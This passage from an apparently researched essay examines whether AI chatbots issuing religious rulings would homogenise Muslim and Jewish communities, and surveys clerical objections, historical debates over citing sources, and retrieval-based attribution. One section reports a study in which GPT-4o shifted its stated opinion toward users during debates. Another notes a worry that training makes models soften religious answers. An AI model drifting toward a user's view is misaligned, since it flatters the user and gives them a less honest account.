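### Losing the knowledge needed to check

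In Qiu and colleagues' model, people do not consider where the AI got its opinion. If they did, they could discount the part that came from their own views, and the feedback loop would lose its effect.

Some theoretical support for checking AI answers comes from work on *Rogers' paradox*, the finding that easy copying may leave a population no better off on average, because people who copy add no new knowledge. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated a population that could also learn from an AI and found that the paradox held unless people could reject the AI's answer after it failed and work the problem out themselves. A wrong ruling, unlike faulty code, doesn't visibly fail, so people may not know to reject it.

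Believers also need enough knowledge to check an answer, and AI could reduce that too. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of a person's own circumstances. Someone who works out whether a particular pan is still kosher also learns a principle about how food and heat affect cookware, which they can pass on, whereas someone who gets the right answer from a chatbot learns only about that pan.

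The stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes from one generation to the next like this:

next *X* = 1 / (*S* + 1/(*X* + *A*))

*S* represents how quickly changing circumstances make old knowledge out of date. In religious law, for example, the texts stay the same, but new products and situations keep appearing. *A* is the knowledge people add through their own effort. If *S* = 0.1 and *A* = 5, a stock of knowledge of 5 stays at 5. If *A* is only 1, the stock settles at about 2.7. If people make no effort, it falls from 5 to 3.3, then to 2.5, then to 2, and eventually to almost nothing.

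A decline in general knowledge can reinforce itself, because people gain less from studying their own case when they don't know the general principles. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if people readily cut back their effort to learn, a sufficiently accurate AI causes general knowledge to collapse completely, even though each person was better off taking its advice at the time. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

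*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the risk seriously but says the collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody measured for the paper. It also disputes the assumption that an AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption may hold up better in religious law, because a community can refuse to treat an AI's new legal argument as knowledge.

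Knowledge collapse in this sense differs from homogenization, because people could all know less and still disagree as much as before, with worse arguments. Peterson, quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), uses the term differently, for a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, which is closer to what members of a divided tradition would fear. *Narrowing the Horizon* adds that the information people can easily get also influences which issues they consider important. A minority ruling could remain in print and still drop out of the discussion because chatbots rarely mention it.

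### Do different chatbots give the same answer?

If a community's members use several chatbots that disagree, they won't all get the same opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar different models' answers are. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers on a scale where 1 means practically the same text. For answers from the same model, average similarity was above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. Similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82.

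These figures are less dramatic than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed some of the same answers and found that two answers to one request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Between 20 and 32% of these differing pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

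Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Neither team has a human comparison, so it isn't known how many people would do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. They also found that rewording the request made the answers more varied by most measures, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase.

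Wingate and colleagues found that most models rarely mention religion unprompted. Models differ more when a question is explicitly about religion, for example in which Sunni school's answer they give or whether they encourage someone drawn to Buddhism.

*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* describes current Islamic chatbots as "highly heterogeneous". Their differences protect variety only if they don't all rely on the same few underlying models.

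### Chatbots that move towards the user

A chatbot might also adapt to each person, which would split a community instead of uniting it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group read a statement against their own view. The other two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and the model was instructed to start from the opposite position. In one of these groups, the model also had each person's background and earlier answers.

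On a five-point scale, people who only read the statement changed their opinion by 0.75 points on average. Those who debated the standard chatbot changed by 0.87, and those who debated the personalized one by 0.93. Neither difference from the first group was statistically significant. GPT-4o's stated opinion changed much more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalized one. The difference in opinion between person and chatbot shrank by about half, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the person's position, and people noticed only part of this.

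Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalization amplified the shifts. They may be right, but the difference between the two chatbots is small enough that it could be due to chance. It is also unclear how much the model's position would have shifted without the instruction to start by disagreeing.

If chatbots generally do this, a strict believer and a lenient one would each have their view confirmed. The community would keep its range of opinions, but members might become less willing to listen to each other. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization only replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones, but by their formula the small ones are harder to lock. With a single user, *N* − 1 is 1, so λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1 for lock-in to occur. Someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.2 would avoid it unless the AI weighted that person's confidence at more than five times its face value.

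These results seem to conflict with the trolley experiments, in which ChatGPT's advice changed many people's moral judgments. One possible explanation is that people in the trolley experiments hadn't committed to a view beforehand, while the people debating GPT-4o had just written down an opinion they then had to defend. If that's right, AI answers would narrow opinion mainly on new questions where most members have no view yet, such as cultivated meat. In older disputes, chatbots would tend to give each side answers that partly support its view.

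### What decides between narrowing and fragmentation

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) lists six measurable conditions that determine whether relying on AI makes people's decisions more alike. The paper defines *delegation* as adopting an AI's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or comparison. The table applies the six conditions to a religious community.

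| Condition | Narrowing is more likely if | What the evidence suggests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of providers | Most members use the same few AI models | Many different religious apps exist, but it isn't clear how many people use each |
| Similarity between models | Different models give the same ruling | Models are alike in leaving religion out, less alike on questions about religion |
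| Personalization | Answers ignore who is asking | GPT-4o moved towards the user in debates |
| Variety of questions and contexts | Members ask the bare question without naming a school | Little is known about how believers phrase their questions |
| Uptake | Many members ask AI | Religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than others do |
| Link between advice and action | Members do what the answer says | Mostly anecdotes, such as the friend with the hallway lights |

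Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also make a falsifiable prediction that homogenization will be strongest where a few models dominate, their advice is similar, and people have little access to other expertise. It should be weaker where models vary, people can contest the advice, or they have other ways of deciding. A town whose residents often consult a local rabbi should therefore keep more of its variety of belief than a scattered community whose members have nobody else to ask, even if both use the same chatbot equally often.

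They also argue that AI companies wouldn't stop this loop by filtering AI-written text out of their training data, though doing so helps to keep models from degrading by learning from their own output. If a teacher has adopted a chatbot's view on slaughter and writes a sermon about it without any AI, the sermon is human text, and the next model still learns the chatbot's view from it.

A search found no studies that measure homogenization within a religious community. WildChat comes closest, but it groups religion with morality and politics, and its users do not share a community. To measure this properly, researchers would need to put the same open questions to the same members every year, ask which ruling they follow, and record how often they consult AI and how often they consult a scholar.

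Suppose five rulings on cultivated meat start with 20% of members each, and ten years later one has 80% and the others 5% each. Counting the surviving opinions would miss this change, because all five still have followers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a better statistic for their metaphors, the *effective number*, which is the number of equally popular options that would give the same variety. For this community it would have fallen from 5 to about 2.2.

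## What religious authorities object to, and who disagrees with them

Researchers worry that AI will make a community's beliefs more alike. Muslim and Jewish authorities who have spoken against AI rulings mostly give other reasons, such as the models' mistakes or the lack of a responsible person behind the answer. Many of them also want to use AI.

### What Muslim authorities have ruled

The most direct ruling comes from Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa body. Someone who often asked AI apps religious questions wrote in to ask whether this was allowed. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, the Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, answered that Muslims may not rely on such apps to obtain a fatwa. The Arabic original is dated 22 September 2025.

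Ayyad objects to AI fatwas but not to AI in general, since a tool takes on the legal status of whatever people use it for. Some of his reasons concern performance. The apps' answers can be wrong or contradict established rulings, they follow no sound legal method, and they may miss that a ruling based on custom has to change when the custom does. His other reasons concern the mufti as a person, who must be a Muslim, honest and upright. He says people shouldn't rely on anyone who lacks these qualities, however learned.

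The conclusion mentions only the performance of "current" applications, so a reader could treat the ban as temporary, though a reader could also point to the personal qualities and call it permanent. Like most fatwas, this one is only advisory.

In January 2026, according to Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, Ayyad also issued a ruling that forbade relying solely on AI to interpret the Quran and sent readers to established commentaries and trusted scholars. The word "solely" seems to allow using a chatbot to find a commentary and then reading it. On television that July, one of Ayyad's advisers, Mustafa Abdel Karim, called ChatGPT a useful research aid but compared relying on it for fatwas to getting medical treatment from someone who isn't a doctor, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026).

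Egypt's religious establishment also wants to build AI tools. Delegations from more than 80 countries met in Cairo on 12 and 13 August 2025 to discuss how to train muftis in the age of AI, and Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* lists what they agreed. The fifteenth recommendation is to warn the public about religious answers from AI applications that nobody has reviewed. The thirteenth is to develop AI tools for "moderate fatwa" in many languages, and the sixth is to build applications that make it easier to derive rulings from the original sources, with specialists in charge.

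Ayyad's fatwa came six weeks later and makes no exception for reviewed tools. The two positions are compatible if the tools only retrieve fatwas that scholars have already written, or if a scholar approves each new answer.

Turkey's Diyanet held a similar meeting in Istanbul on 23 and 24 November 2026, with 100 representatives from 52 countries, according to Malatya Haber's *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026). In the closing declaration, quoted in Yeni Asya's *Haktan yana durun* (2026), the participants accepted AI applications as research tools but agreed that nobody should treat them as a fatwa authority. They reasoned that the applications, because of the way they are built, lack legal method, knowledge of context and human responsibility. Unlike Ayyad, they didn't limit their conclusion to current applications.

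The International Islamic Fiqh Academy did not address fatwas when it discussed AI at its May 2025 session in Doha. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits people to develop and use AI on six conditions, including a lawful purpose, respect for religions, and honesty and proper documentation. The resolution neither approves nor bans AI fatwas, though a chatbot that invents a source would presumably fail the honesty condition.

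Indonesia's religious affairs ministry has commented without issuing a ruling. In July 2026 Muchlis M. Hanafi, a ministry official, told Republika that AI suits young people because it is fast, easy to reach and always available, but that speed often takes priority over depth (*Kemenag*, 2026). According to the summary in *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), he also said that technology can't fully replace context, method and wisdom, and that people who need a fatwa must still go to scholars and religious institutions.

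### What rabbis have written

No single body speaks for Judaism, and the Jewish statements come from individual rabbis. Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical seminary in New York, wrote the most detailed one for Torah To-Go's *Illuminating the Future* (2024). He imagines an AI that is trained on all rabbinic literature and beats every student at the seminary in a blind test on new questions. He writes that people should follow the AI if a psak (a ruling on Jewish law) were like the solution to a maths problem, but he gives ten overlapping reasons why they shouldn't, some fundamental and some "theoretically solvable".

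His first three reasons are that a psak is something a human being creates, that the Torah directs Jews to the scholars of their own time, and that a psak can change an object's legal status. He next argues that legal reasoning isn't mathematics, that God helps rabbis who rule, that values shape a decision along with rules, and that a rabbi must foresee its consequences. His last three reasons are that apprenticeship teaches what books can't, that a rabbi's training goes back through his teachers to Sinai, and that ruling requires creativity.

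Hershel Schachter, one of the rabbis who ruled on cultivated meat, has taken the opposite view. Joshua Waxman, a computer scientist at the same university, reports in Torah To-Go that Schachter said on a podcast that a program could give a valid psak by calculating it from a database of legal facts. After his students showed him ChatGPT's inaccurate summary of one of his own positions, Schachter said he had meant a perfect program, which would also have to sense when hardship justifies leniency.

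Chaim Hillel Raskin, a rabbi in the Israeli city of Petach Tikvah, thinks even good software couldn't replace a rabbi. In *AI Paskening Halacha*, he objects to the errors he sees in today's AI and gives several other reasons, including the need for a living rabbi with a soul.

Some Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews opposed using AI software for anything. In September 2023, a reader commenting on *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings (Column 590)*, by the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, described posters in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak that called it worse than the internet. The reader had also read that the leader of the Bobov Hasidim compared it to the sin of the Tree of Knowledge. This account is secondhand, but the comparison with the internet suggests that the opposition came more from fear of what believers might see online than from a view about who may issue religious rulings.

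### Which objections would survive a model that made no mistakes?

The objections differ greatly in how strongly they would apply to a model that never misreported a source and never made a reasoning error that a panel of good jurists would recognise.

| Objection | Against a model that made no mistakes |
|---|---|
| Its answers contain errors | Disappears |
| It doesn't know the asker's circumstances | Remains, unless it asks and the person tells it |
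| It has no piety, licence or accountability | Remains |
| It is outside the chain of teachers and students | Partly remains |
| The asker loses a relationship with a scholar | Remains |
| People stop using religious institutions | Grows stronger |

Almost everyone complains about errors, and this is the complaint most likely to be resolved as models improve. Newer models already make fewer errors about religious law than those of 2024. Waxman thought that year that some accuracy problems were probably insurmountable, but he based this on riddles that models got wrong at the time.

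Waxman also worries that AI companies train their models to avoid offending people, because Jewish law sometimes conflicts with the values behind that training. For example, a model might hesitate to discourage a Jew from marrying a non-Jew. The company might consider the softened answer an improvement, even though a rabbi would call it an error.

The objection that an AI doesn't know the asker is largely separate from the objection that it makes mistakes, since a brilliant jurist who received the same one-line message would know just as little. Raskin notes that rabbis have been reluctant to answer certain questions by phone or text when they didn't know the person asking. Wiederblank's example is the old practice of telling someone with a chicken of doubtful kosher status to give it to a pauper. The rabbi had found the meat permissible only in cases of hardship, so a poor family could eat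 it, but a family that could afford another chicken could not.

A model could prompt the asker for details about money, but it would have more trouble with Wiederblank's other example, an asker with obsessive-compulsive disorder, whom he would answer very differently. Such a person may not mention the disorder or even know they have it, but a rabbi who has known them for years might have noticed it. Wiederblank grants that a machine could in theory learn to take such things into account.

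Wiederblank also expects a rabbi to consider how a ruling will affect the community. Moshe Feinstein, a leading 20th-century authority, forbade microphones on the Sabbath but permitted hearing aids, although the two raise many of the same legal questions. Wiederblank attributes part of the difference to how allowing microphones or forbidding hearing aids would have changed the Sabbath. A model that answers one person at a time could make the same kind of forecast, but its developer would have to decide which community's Sabbath it should protect.

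The objections about piety, licence and accountability hardly depend on how well an AI performs. Ayyad's first condition for a mufti is being a Muslim, and improving software doesn't make it one. Raskin argues that the Torah tells Jews to bring their questions to judges living "in your days", and that only a soul in a body can fulfil this role. Another reader of Abraham's column wrote that a rabbi, unlike an AI, is bound by the commandments he rules on.

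Wiederblank develops this with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about whether a certain oven was ritually impure. A voice from heaven declared him right, but the majority overruled it because the Torah "is not in heaven". The Ran, a medieval commentator, held that Eliezer was right but that Jews still had to follow the majority. A model that never erred would be in much the same position as the voice, since its answers would be correct but would not count in the decision.

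Some medieval authorities also held that when a qualified rabbi rules a piece of meat forbidden, the ruling itself makes it forbidden, unless he was plainly mistaken. A drunk rabbi's ruling has no such effect even if he gets the law right, and Wiederblank thinks a computer's wouldn't either. On this view, someone who gets the answer "forbidden" from a chatbot could still ask a rabbi without breaking the rule against seeking a second opinion, because nobody has ruled yet.

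A chatbot's lack of accountability is easier to fix than its lack of piety. If a scholar reads, corrects and signs the model's draft, the person who asked knows who is responsible for the answer. But reviewing every draft takes time, so people lose much of the speed that draws them to chatbots.

Raskin and Wiederblank both believe that God helps a rabbi to rule correctly. Raskin tells a story about Yechezkel Landau, an 18th-century rabbi whose challengers tested him when he was young. He answered every question correctly except one they had made up, because heaven had given him no help with a case that didn't exist. If that's how divine help works, an examination can't measure it, since exam questions are made up too. Wiederblank is more tentative, asking only who is to say that machines would receive the same help.

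The chain of transmission includes knowledge and lineage. Raskin writes that students absorb much of a rabbi's skill during an apprenticeship, including which minority opinions he may combine and which he should leave alone, and that each community has its own tradition about this. Wiederblank describes bringing a legal analysis to his teacher, Mordechai Willig, who told him that the analysis might be right but the conclusion was wrong because of what would happen if Wiederblank told people that. A model could learn some of this if rabbis wrote it down, but it could not acquire the lineage, which Maimonides traced through forty generations from Moses to the editors of the Talmud.

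Wiederblank adds that rulings based entirely on earlier masters' writings would end the tradition's development, since each student is supposed to contribute something new. He also thinks that true creativity is uniquely human. That claim about technology may prove false, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a community that stopped asking its rabbis questions would have fewer inventive rabbis even if the AI were very inventive.

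Yuval Cherlow, another Israeli rabbi, is most concerned about the loss of a relationship. In a lecture that Abraham summarises, he says that people often ask a legal question in order to begin a relationship with the rabbi, who should go on to talk with them about other things. The Christian theologian Jonas Simmerlein made the same point about worship after an experimental church service led by a chatbot, saying of a human priest that "he performs funerals, he has known them since birth". Even a flawless answer wouldn't replace that relationship, though someone who only wants to know about a soup mix may not need it.

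A model that made no errors would make the loss of religious institutions worse, because people would have less reason to return to them. The Cairo delegates described official fatwa bodies as a shield against erroneous fatwas and intellectual disorder. In Middle East Forum's *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student in New Delhi, argues that debates about accuracy miss the larger change. He thinks whoever controls the platform will decide which answers believers see first, and will gain power over religious conduct without interpreting a text.

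### Too many voices or too few?

Fatwa bodies seem to worry about fragmentation, the opposite of what worries researchers who study homogenization. The Istanbul declaration warns that information technology is dragging Muslim societies into "fatwa confusion". At the same meeting, Safi Arpaguş, who heads the Diyanet, said that uncontrolled digital media pollute religious knowledge and called for a trusted digital platform to counter the confusion (Haberler, *Diyanet Başkanı Arpaguş, fetva karmaşasına karşı dijital platform çağrısı yaptı*, 2026). The Cairo delegates feared that careless digital fatwas would fragment society.

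But much of this criticism is about the internet in general. When the United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council told the public in July 2026 to use only official institutions, it was warning about social media and anonymous accounts (Ata 2026, *Seeking a fatwa?*). If chatbots typically keep giving Turkey's "official answer", as they did when Koru argued with them, AI may even be reducing the confusion that the Diyanet complains of.

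Researchers are not alone in worrying about uniformity. Wiederblank's fear that machine rulings would end the tradition's development is close to this worry, as is Raskin's insistence that each community has its own tradition. Even the Cairo recommendations include respect for the particularities of local communities. Ayyad's point about custom also implies that one answer for every country would often be wrong.

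The contrast holds for state-backed Muslim bodies, at least in this handful of statements, but not for clerics in general. The difference may have more to do with their roles than with AI. A national fatwa council exists partly to give a whole country one answer, while Raskin is responsible for one community and expects a nearby rabbi to rule differently.

Both worries could be justified. People today may hear too many unqualified preachers, and their children may hear too few voices if a few AI models replace those preachers. Arpaguş's platform would help with the first problem but could worsen the second if it succeeded.

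### Abraham's case for letting AI rule

Abraham argues that nothing in principle prevents an AI from ruling on Jewish law. In his 2023 column, he thought ChatGPT fell well short of the required standard, but he expected AI to reach it in time. His website now offers an AI assistant based on his writings and lectures.

He begins with self-driving cars. People dread a machine that makes life-and-death decisions, he writes, although human drivers make far more mistakes and don't agree on the hard moral cases either. He thinks much of the opposition to AI rulings is a similar phobia. As an example, he cites Rabbi Menashe Klein's remark that he preferred a Torah scroll checked by a person who had made a mistake to one checked by a computer that hadn't.

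Abraham is replying to Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi who said that only human thought can decide Jewish law. Abraham thinks Ariel could mean two things. If he means that a computer's reasoning may be bad, Abraham says, rabbis can test it with their ordination exams. If it passes, people can rely on it as they would on a human who passed. Abraham concedes that most legal questions have no single correct conclusion, so the examiners would have to judge the quality of the arguments.

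If Ariel means that a computer lacks the authority to rule, Abraham replies that today's rabbis lack it too. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, had formal authority: Jews had to obey it because of its office. Modern posekim have only expertise. Nobody has to obey them, but people reasonably assume their rulings are likely to be correct. A machine with the same expertise would deserve the same trust. Some communities give their local rabbi formal authority, but only by consent, and Abraham says they could give a cattle herder the same authority in the same way.

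This is close to Raz's normal justification thesis, on which it doesn't matter whether the adviser is a person or a machine. When a reader asked Abraham whether a non-Jew's ruling would then be valid too, he answered that the only concern is whether the person might not tell the truth, and that anyone without that concern should learn from them.

Abraham replies to the objection about circumstances that a rabbi shouldn't tailor the ruling to the person at all. The rabbi should set out the legal options and the "price" of each, and the person should choose. An AI could do the same, and anyone who wants advice about the choice can talk to a human being. The chatbot Abraham defends would therefore inform a person's deliberation without pre-empting it, unlike one that only answers "yes, you may eat it."

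Wiederblank's essay contains an answer to the claim about authority. He cites the medieval *Sefer ha-Chinuch*, which says the commandment to obey the Sanhedrin also requires obeying the leading scholar of each generation. If that's right, modern rabbis have inherited some formal authority, and the main premise of Abraham's argument is false. Expertise alone would then not make an AI a posek, just as knowing the law doesn't make someone a judge.

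A person who relies on a rabbi's honest mistake has still done as the Torah directs. Wiederblank recalls a town in the Talmud that followed Rabbi Eliezer in doing certain work on the Sabbath to prepare for a circumcision. The law as later settled treats that work as a grave violation, yet the townspeople were rewarded because they had followed their own rabbi. Relying on a chatbot's mistake would offer no such protection, so a rabbi would be the safer choice even if the two were equally accurate.

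Abraham could reply that this assumes the directions exclude machines, which is the point in dispute. The underlying disagreement is probably about whether a psak is mainly a discovery about the law or mainly an act by someone entitled to perform it. Schachter's remarks about a perfect program suggest that a prominent posek can at least consider the first view.

The argument is harder to apply to Islam. A mufti's standing also rests largely on learning, but according to a classical manual Ayyad quotes, learning isn't enough without good character. A Muslim making Abraham's argument might answer that the character requirement exists to exclude liars and people with ulterior motives, and that a model proven honest serves the same purpose. A traditional jurist could respond that the mufti speaks in God's name and that character is part of the office.

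### People with no scholar they can reach or trust

Many of the objections assume that the person asking has a good scholar to go to. Some people don't, such as a convert in a town without a mosque, a teenager too embarrassed to ask the rabbi who eats with her parents, or a man whose only local cleric belongs to a movement he rejects. Without a chatbot, they may use a search engine, listen to a stranger on YouTube or guess. A chatbot doesn't replace a relationship with a scholar for them, and its answer may be better than a website's because it can take some of their circumstances into account.

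Trust is a separate problem from distance. Ali points out that Middle Eastern governments regulate clerics, mosques and fatwa bodies because religious authority affects the political order. A citizen who suspects the official mufti of protecting the government might prefer a source that the government doesn't run. But a company would run that source, and it may have to please governments too.

Religious authorities have partly conceded the point about access. Hanafi listed speed and constant availability as real attractions. The Istanbul declaration urges fatwa bodies to become more visible online and make fatwas easier to get, and it names converts as a priority, partly because others may exploit them. In effect, the clerics propose giving people who can't reach a scholar a better way to reach one. That may well be the best solution where it happens, but it doesn't help a convert who needs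 an answer now and still can't reach a scholar.

Wiederblank is stricter and holds that everyone must find a posek and follow his rulings, whether lenient or strict. He warns that people who search online find some lenient authorities and decide that is good enough, or find some strict ones and needlessly forbid themselves something. The Talmud condemns as wicked anyone who adopts the leniencies of both Hillel's and Shammai's houses, and compares someone who adopts all their stringencies to a blind man groping in the dark. A chatbot makes it easier to pick and choose rulings this way, since anyone who dislikes the first answer can rephrase the question and try again.

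The access argument is stronger if most believers who consult chatbots have nobody else to ask, because they then gain a lot and the scholars lose little. Believers who could easily call a rabbi or imam gain mainly convenience. The available surveys don't separate these groups, though the religious Americans who asked chatbots for moral advice also consulted plenty of people.

### Are clerics defending their own position?

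Clerics who tell people not to ask AI may have a conflict of interest, because they are also telling people to keep asking clerics. Wiederblank admits in his essay that he "may have a vested interest". Abraham asked ChatGPT whether AI should rule on Jewish law and joked that this was no worse than asking a rabbi, since both have a stake in the answer. ChatGPT replied that AI should assist rabbis, not replace them, which Abraham found very similar to Cherlow's conclusion.

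The charge that religious authorities are guarding against competition has some basis. The Cairo delegates warned against AI tools that nobody had reviewed, called for new tools of their own, and told the public to use accredited institutions. Under that policy, an AI tool's acceptability could depend less on its accuracy than on who controls it. The Emirati council's demand that people use only official institutions shows that such bodies want to keep out human competitors as well as software.

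But a self-interested motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and Abdel Karim's comparison with medicine is a fair reply. Laws that bar unqualified people from practising raise doctors' incomes, but they also make patients safer. Some of the clerics have accepted things that a profession protecting its own position might have resisted. Schachter allowed that a perfect program could do his job, Ayyad limited his conclusion to current applications, and nearly all the clerics welcome AI for research, which is a good part of a scholar's work.

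Religious authorities give up little by making these concessions while the perfect program doesn't exist. Their motives would be easier to judge if an independent group built a tool that scholars from several schools had checked and found reliable. A fatwa body concerned mainly with preventing bad rulings could recommend it, perhaps with a warning to bring difficult cases to a mufti, while one concerned mainly with protecting its own position would still tell people to avoid it.

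## Attributing every view to its source

Most of the clerics who reject AI fatwas still accept AI as a research aid. One way to keep a model in that role is *attribution*, which means naming the scholar, school, text or body behind each view in an answer. If a model reports that Nahdlatul Ulama forbids cultivated meat and the Fiqh Academy permits it, the model has not issued a ruling, so the choice stays with the person asking and their community. Jewish scholars argued in the 12th century about whether a book of law should name its sources in this way.

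### Maimonides' code and its first critic

In 1177 Maimonides, a jurist in Egypt, began the *Mishneh Torah*, a code of Jewish law in about 15,000 short paragraphs. Earlier codes generally summarised the Talmud's discussion before giving a conclusion. Maimonides left out the discussion, the sources and the rejected opinions, and nearly always stated a single rule. He wrote that anyone who read the Torah and then his code would need no other book.

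Jewish Virtual Library's *Codification of Law* gives some of Maimonides's reasons for leaving competing opinions and their sources out of his legal code. He thought that a list of opinions would confuse readers and make the code less useful. The Karaites, Jews who rejected rabbinic law, also complained that rabbis relied on the statements of individuals, so he wanted to present the law as something that many people had handed down to many others. In his *Letter to Jonathan ha-Kohen of Lunel*, he added that long discussions tire students and lead them to rule wrongly.

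Abraham ben David, who headed an academy in Provence, read the whole code and wrote short, often sharp notes on it. In his opening objection, translated by My Jewish Learning, he says that a judge inclined to permit something might change his mind on learning that a greater scholar forbade it, but the code doesn't show who forbade what. He adds that a judge with his own tradition has no reason to give it up for a view whose author he can't identify. Where earlier authorities had disagreed, Maimonides had simply picked one, and Abraham asked, "Why should I be governed by his choice if it seems wrong to me?" The legal historian Menachem Elon, using the same word as Raz, comments that the code had "preempted" the judge's chance to decide.

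About a century later, Asher ben Jehiel, a German scholar who became a leading authority in Spain, reviewed a decision by a judge named Mazli'ah. Asher went back to the passage in the Talmud and showed that the judge had relied on the code and misunderstood it. He concluded that nobody should rule from the code without knowing its sources. So leaving out the sources could lead a judge to a wrong decision as well as take away his choice.

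Not everyone thought judges should go back to the sources. Joseph ibn Migash, a Spanish scholar whom Maimonides greatly admired, had argued that it was better for a judge who couldn't follow the Talmud to rule from a code than from the Talmud alone, because nobody in his time knew the Talmud well enough to avoid mistakes. A layperson who receives five footnoted rulings from a chatbot is in a similar position.

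Maimonides conceded that he should have listed his sources in a separate book, but he never wrote it. Other scholars supplied them in hundreds of commentaries, and for centuries printers set Abraham ben David's notes beside the code. Readers with enough training could again see where a rule came from and who disputed it. The commentaries also left the law less uniform than before, although Maimonides had wanted to make it more uniform. Many people went on using the code as he intended, and some communities passed ordinances requiring their judges to follow it.

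### Two communities on one page

Joseph Karo, a 16th-century rabbi in Safed, tried to satisfy both sides by writing two books. The *Beit Yosef*, which took him 20 years, discusses the sources and the opinions of 32 leading scholars. The *Shulḥan Arukh*, first printed in Venice in 1565, contains only the conclusions, in language simple enough for young students. Anyone who doubted a rule in the short book could look up the reasoning in the long one.

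Karo usually took three earlier authorities, Isaac Alfasi, Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel, and followed any two who agreed. This method was quick and predictable, but it left out much of what the Ashkenazic Jews of Germany and Poland did.

Moses Isserles, the rabbi of Kraków, feared that students would read Karo and "drink his words without challenging them", as quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Moshe (Moses) Isserles*. He wrote notes to Karo's text that gave the Ashkenazic ruling wherever it differed, often with a phrase like "thus is the custom". A Kraków edition had combined the text and the notes by 1570, according to The Jewish Press (2020). Isserles left out his sources, although he had criticised an earlier book for its bare rulings. Readers could learn from his notes which community followed the other rule, but the notes did not prove that the rule was right.

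As a result, Sephardic Jews, whose practice Karo's text suited, could use the same book as Ashkenazic Jews. The book still took decades to win acceptance. In *Shulḥan Arukh*, Rabinowitz describes the opposition of Solomon Luria, who objected to all codes on principle, and credits two 17th-century commentaries with securing the book's acceptance. Rabinowitz also cites an estimate that Isserles and later authorities adjusted 60% of Karo's text, so the book did not stop the law from changing. But a community that was neither Sephardic nor Ashkenazic had no notes of its own in the book.

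Abraham ben David wanted names and proofs so that a judge could overrule the code. Isserles helped people find their own community's practice, which most could do without training in the Talmud. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a steak is halal usually needs to know their own community's practice, while a halal committee preparing a ruling needs the kind of names and proofs that Abraham ben David wanted.

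### How a system ties an answer to its sources

Many AI systems that cite sources use *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning they search a library before they write. The developer cuts the books into passages and labels each one with its author and, ideally, its school of thought. Software turns every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When someone asks a question, the software converts it into a list too and picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. The model receives the question and those passages, with instructions to answer from the passages and mark which one supports each sentence. In a careful system, a second model compares each sentence with its passage and flags any that the passage doesn't support.

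In *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies*, Holm compared Usul.ai, which searches large open collections of Islamic texts, with three general chatbots on three questions about Islamic law. Holm gave up to three points per question, and Usul.ai scored 8 out of 9, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Mistral's Le Chat 2. Three questions and a single grader can't establish a ranking. When asked whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims drink alcohol in a Muslim country, ChatGPT answered yes under certain conditions and DeepSeek answered no, yet both cited the same medieval book. Citing a real, relevant book is therefore weak evidence for an answer unless the citation leads to a particular passage.

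Checking a citation can be difficult even for a careful person. Holm also asked about the popular saying "Seek knowledge even unto China", which ChatGPT correctly described as inauthentic. ChatGPT named a medieval history of Baghdad as the source, and Holm marked this as the wrong book by the right author. Holm may have been too strict, because the hadith critic Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani lists the history among the works that record the saying.

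Automatic checks make mistakes too. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge whether an AI answer expressed a given opinion from a Reddit discussion. When a reviewer questioned this method, they compared 100 of the model's judgments with those of human raters, who agreed with 80%. In most of the disagreements, the model had wrongly matched two opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. If half of the 100 judgments were matches, as the description suggests, between a fifth and two-fifths of those matches were wrong.

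Such leniency would be a serious problem in religious law. "Permitted if the cells come from a slaughtered animal" and "permitted if the cells come from a lawful animal" differ by one word, and a lenient checker could easily accept a passage stating one as support for the other.

Retrieval should at least reduce misattribution, which was common in Elmahjub and colleagues' tests. But it can only find rulings that exist. If a system with a library of only classical texts is asked about cultivated meat, it will probably find passages on limbs cut from living animals, and the model may apply them to cells grown in a tank. Every citation in the answer could be accurate, but the ruling would be the model's own, because none of the cited jurists had considered cultivated meat.

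### What religious chatbots cite

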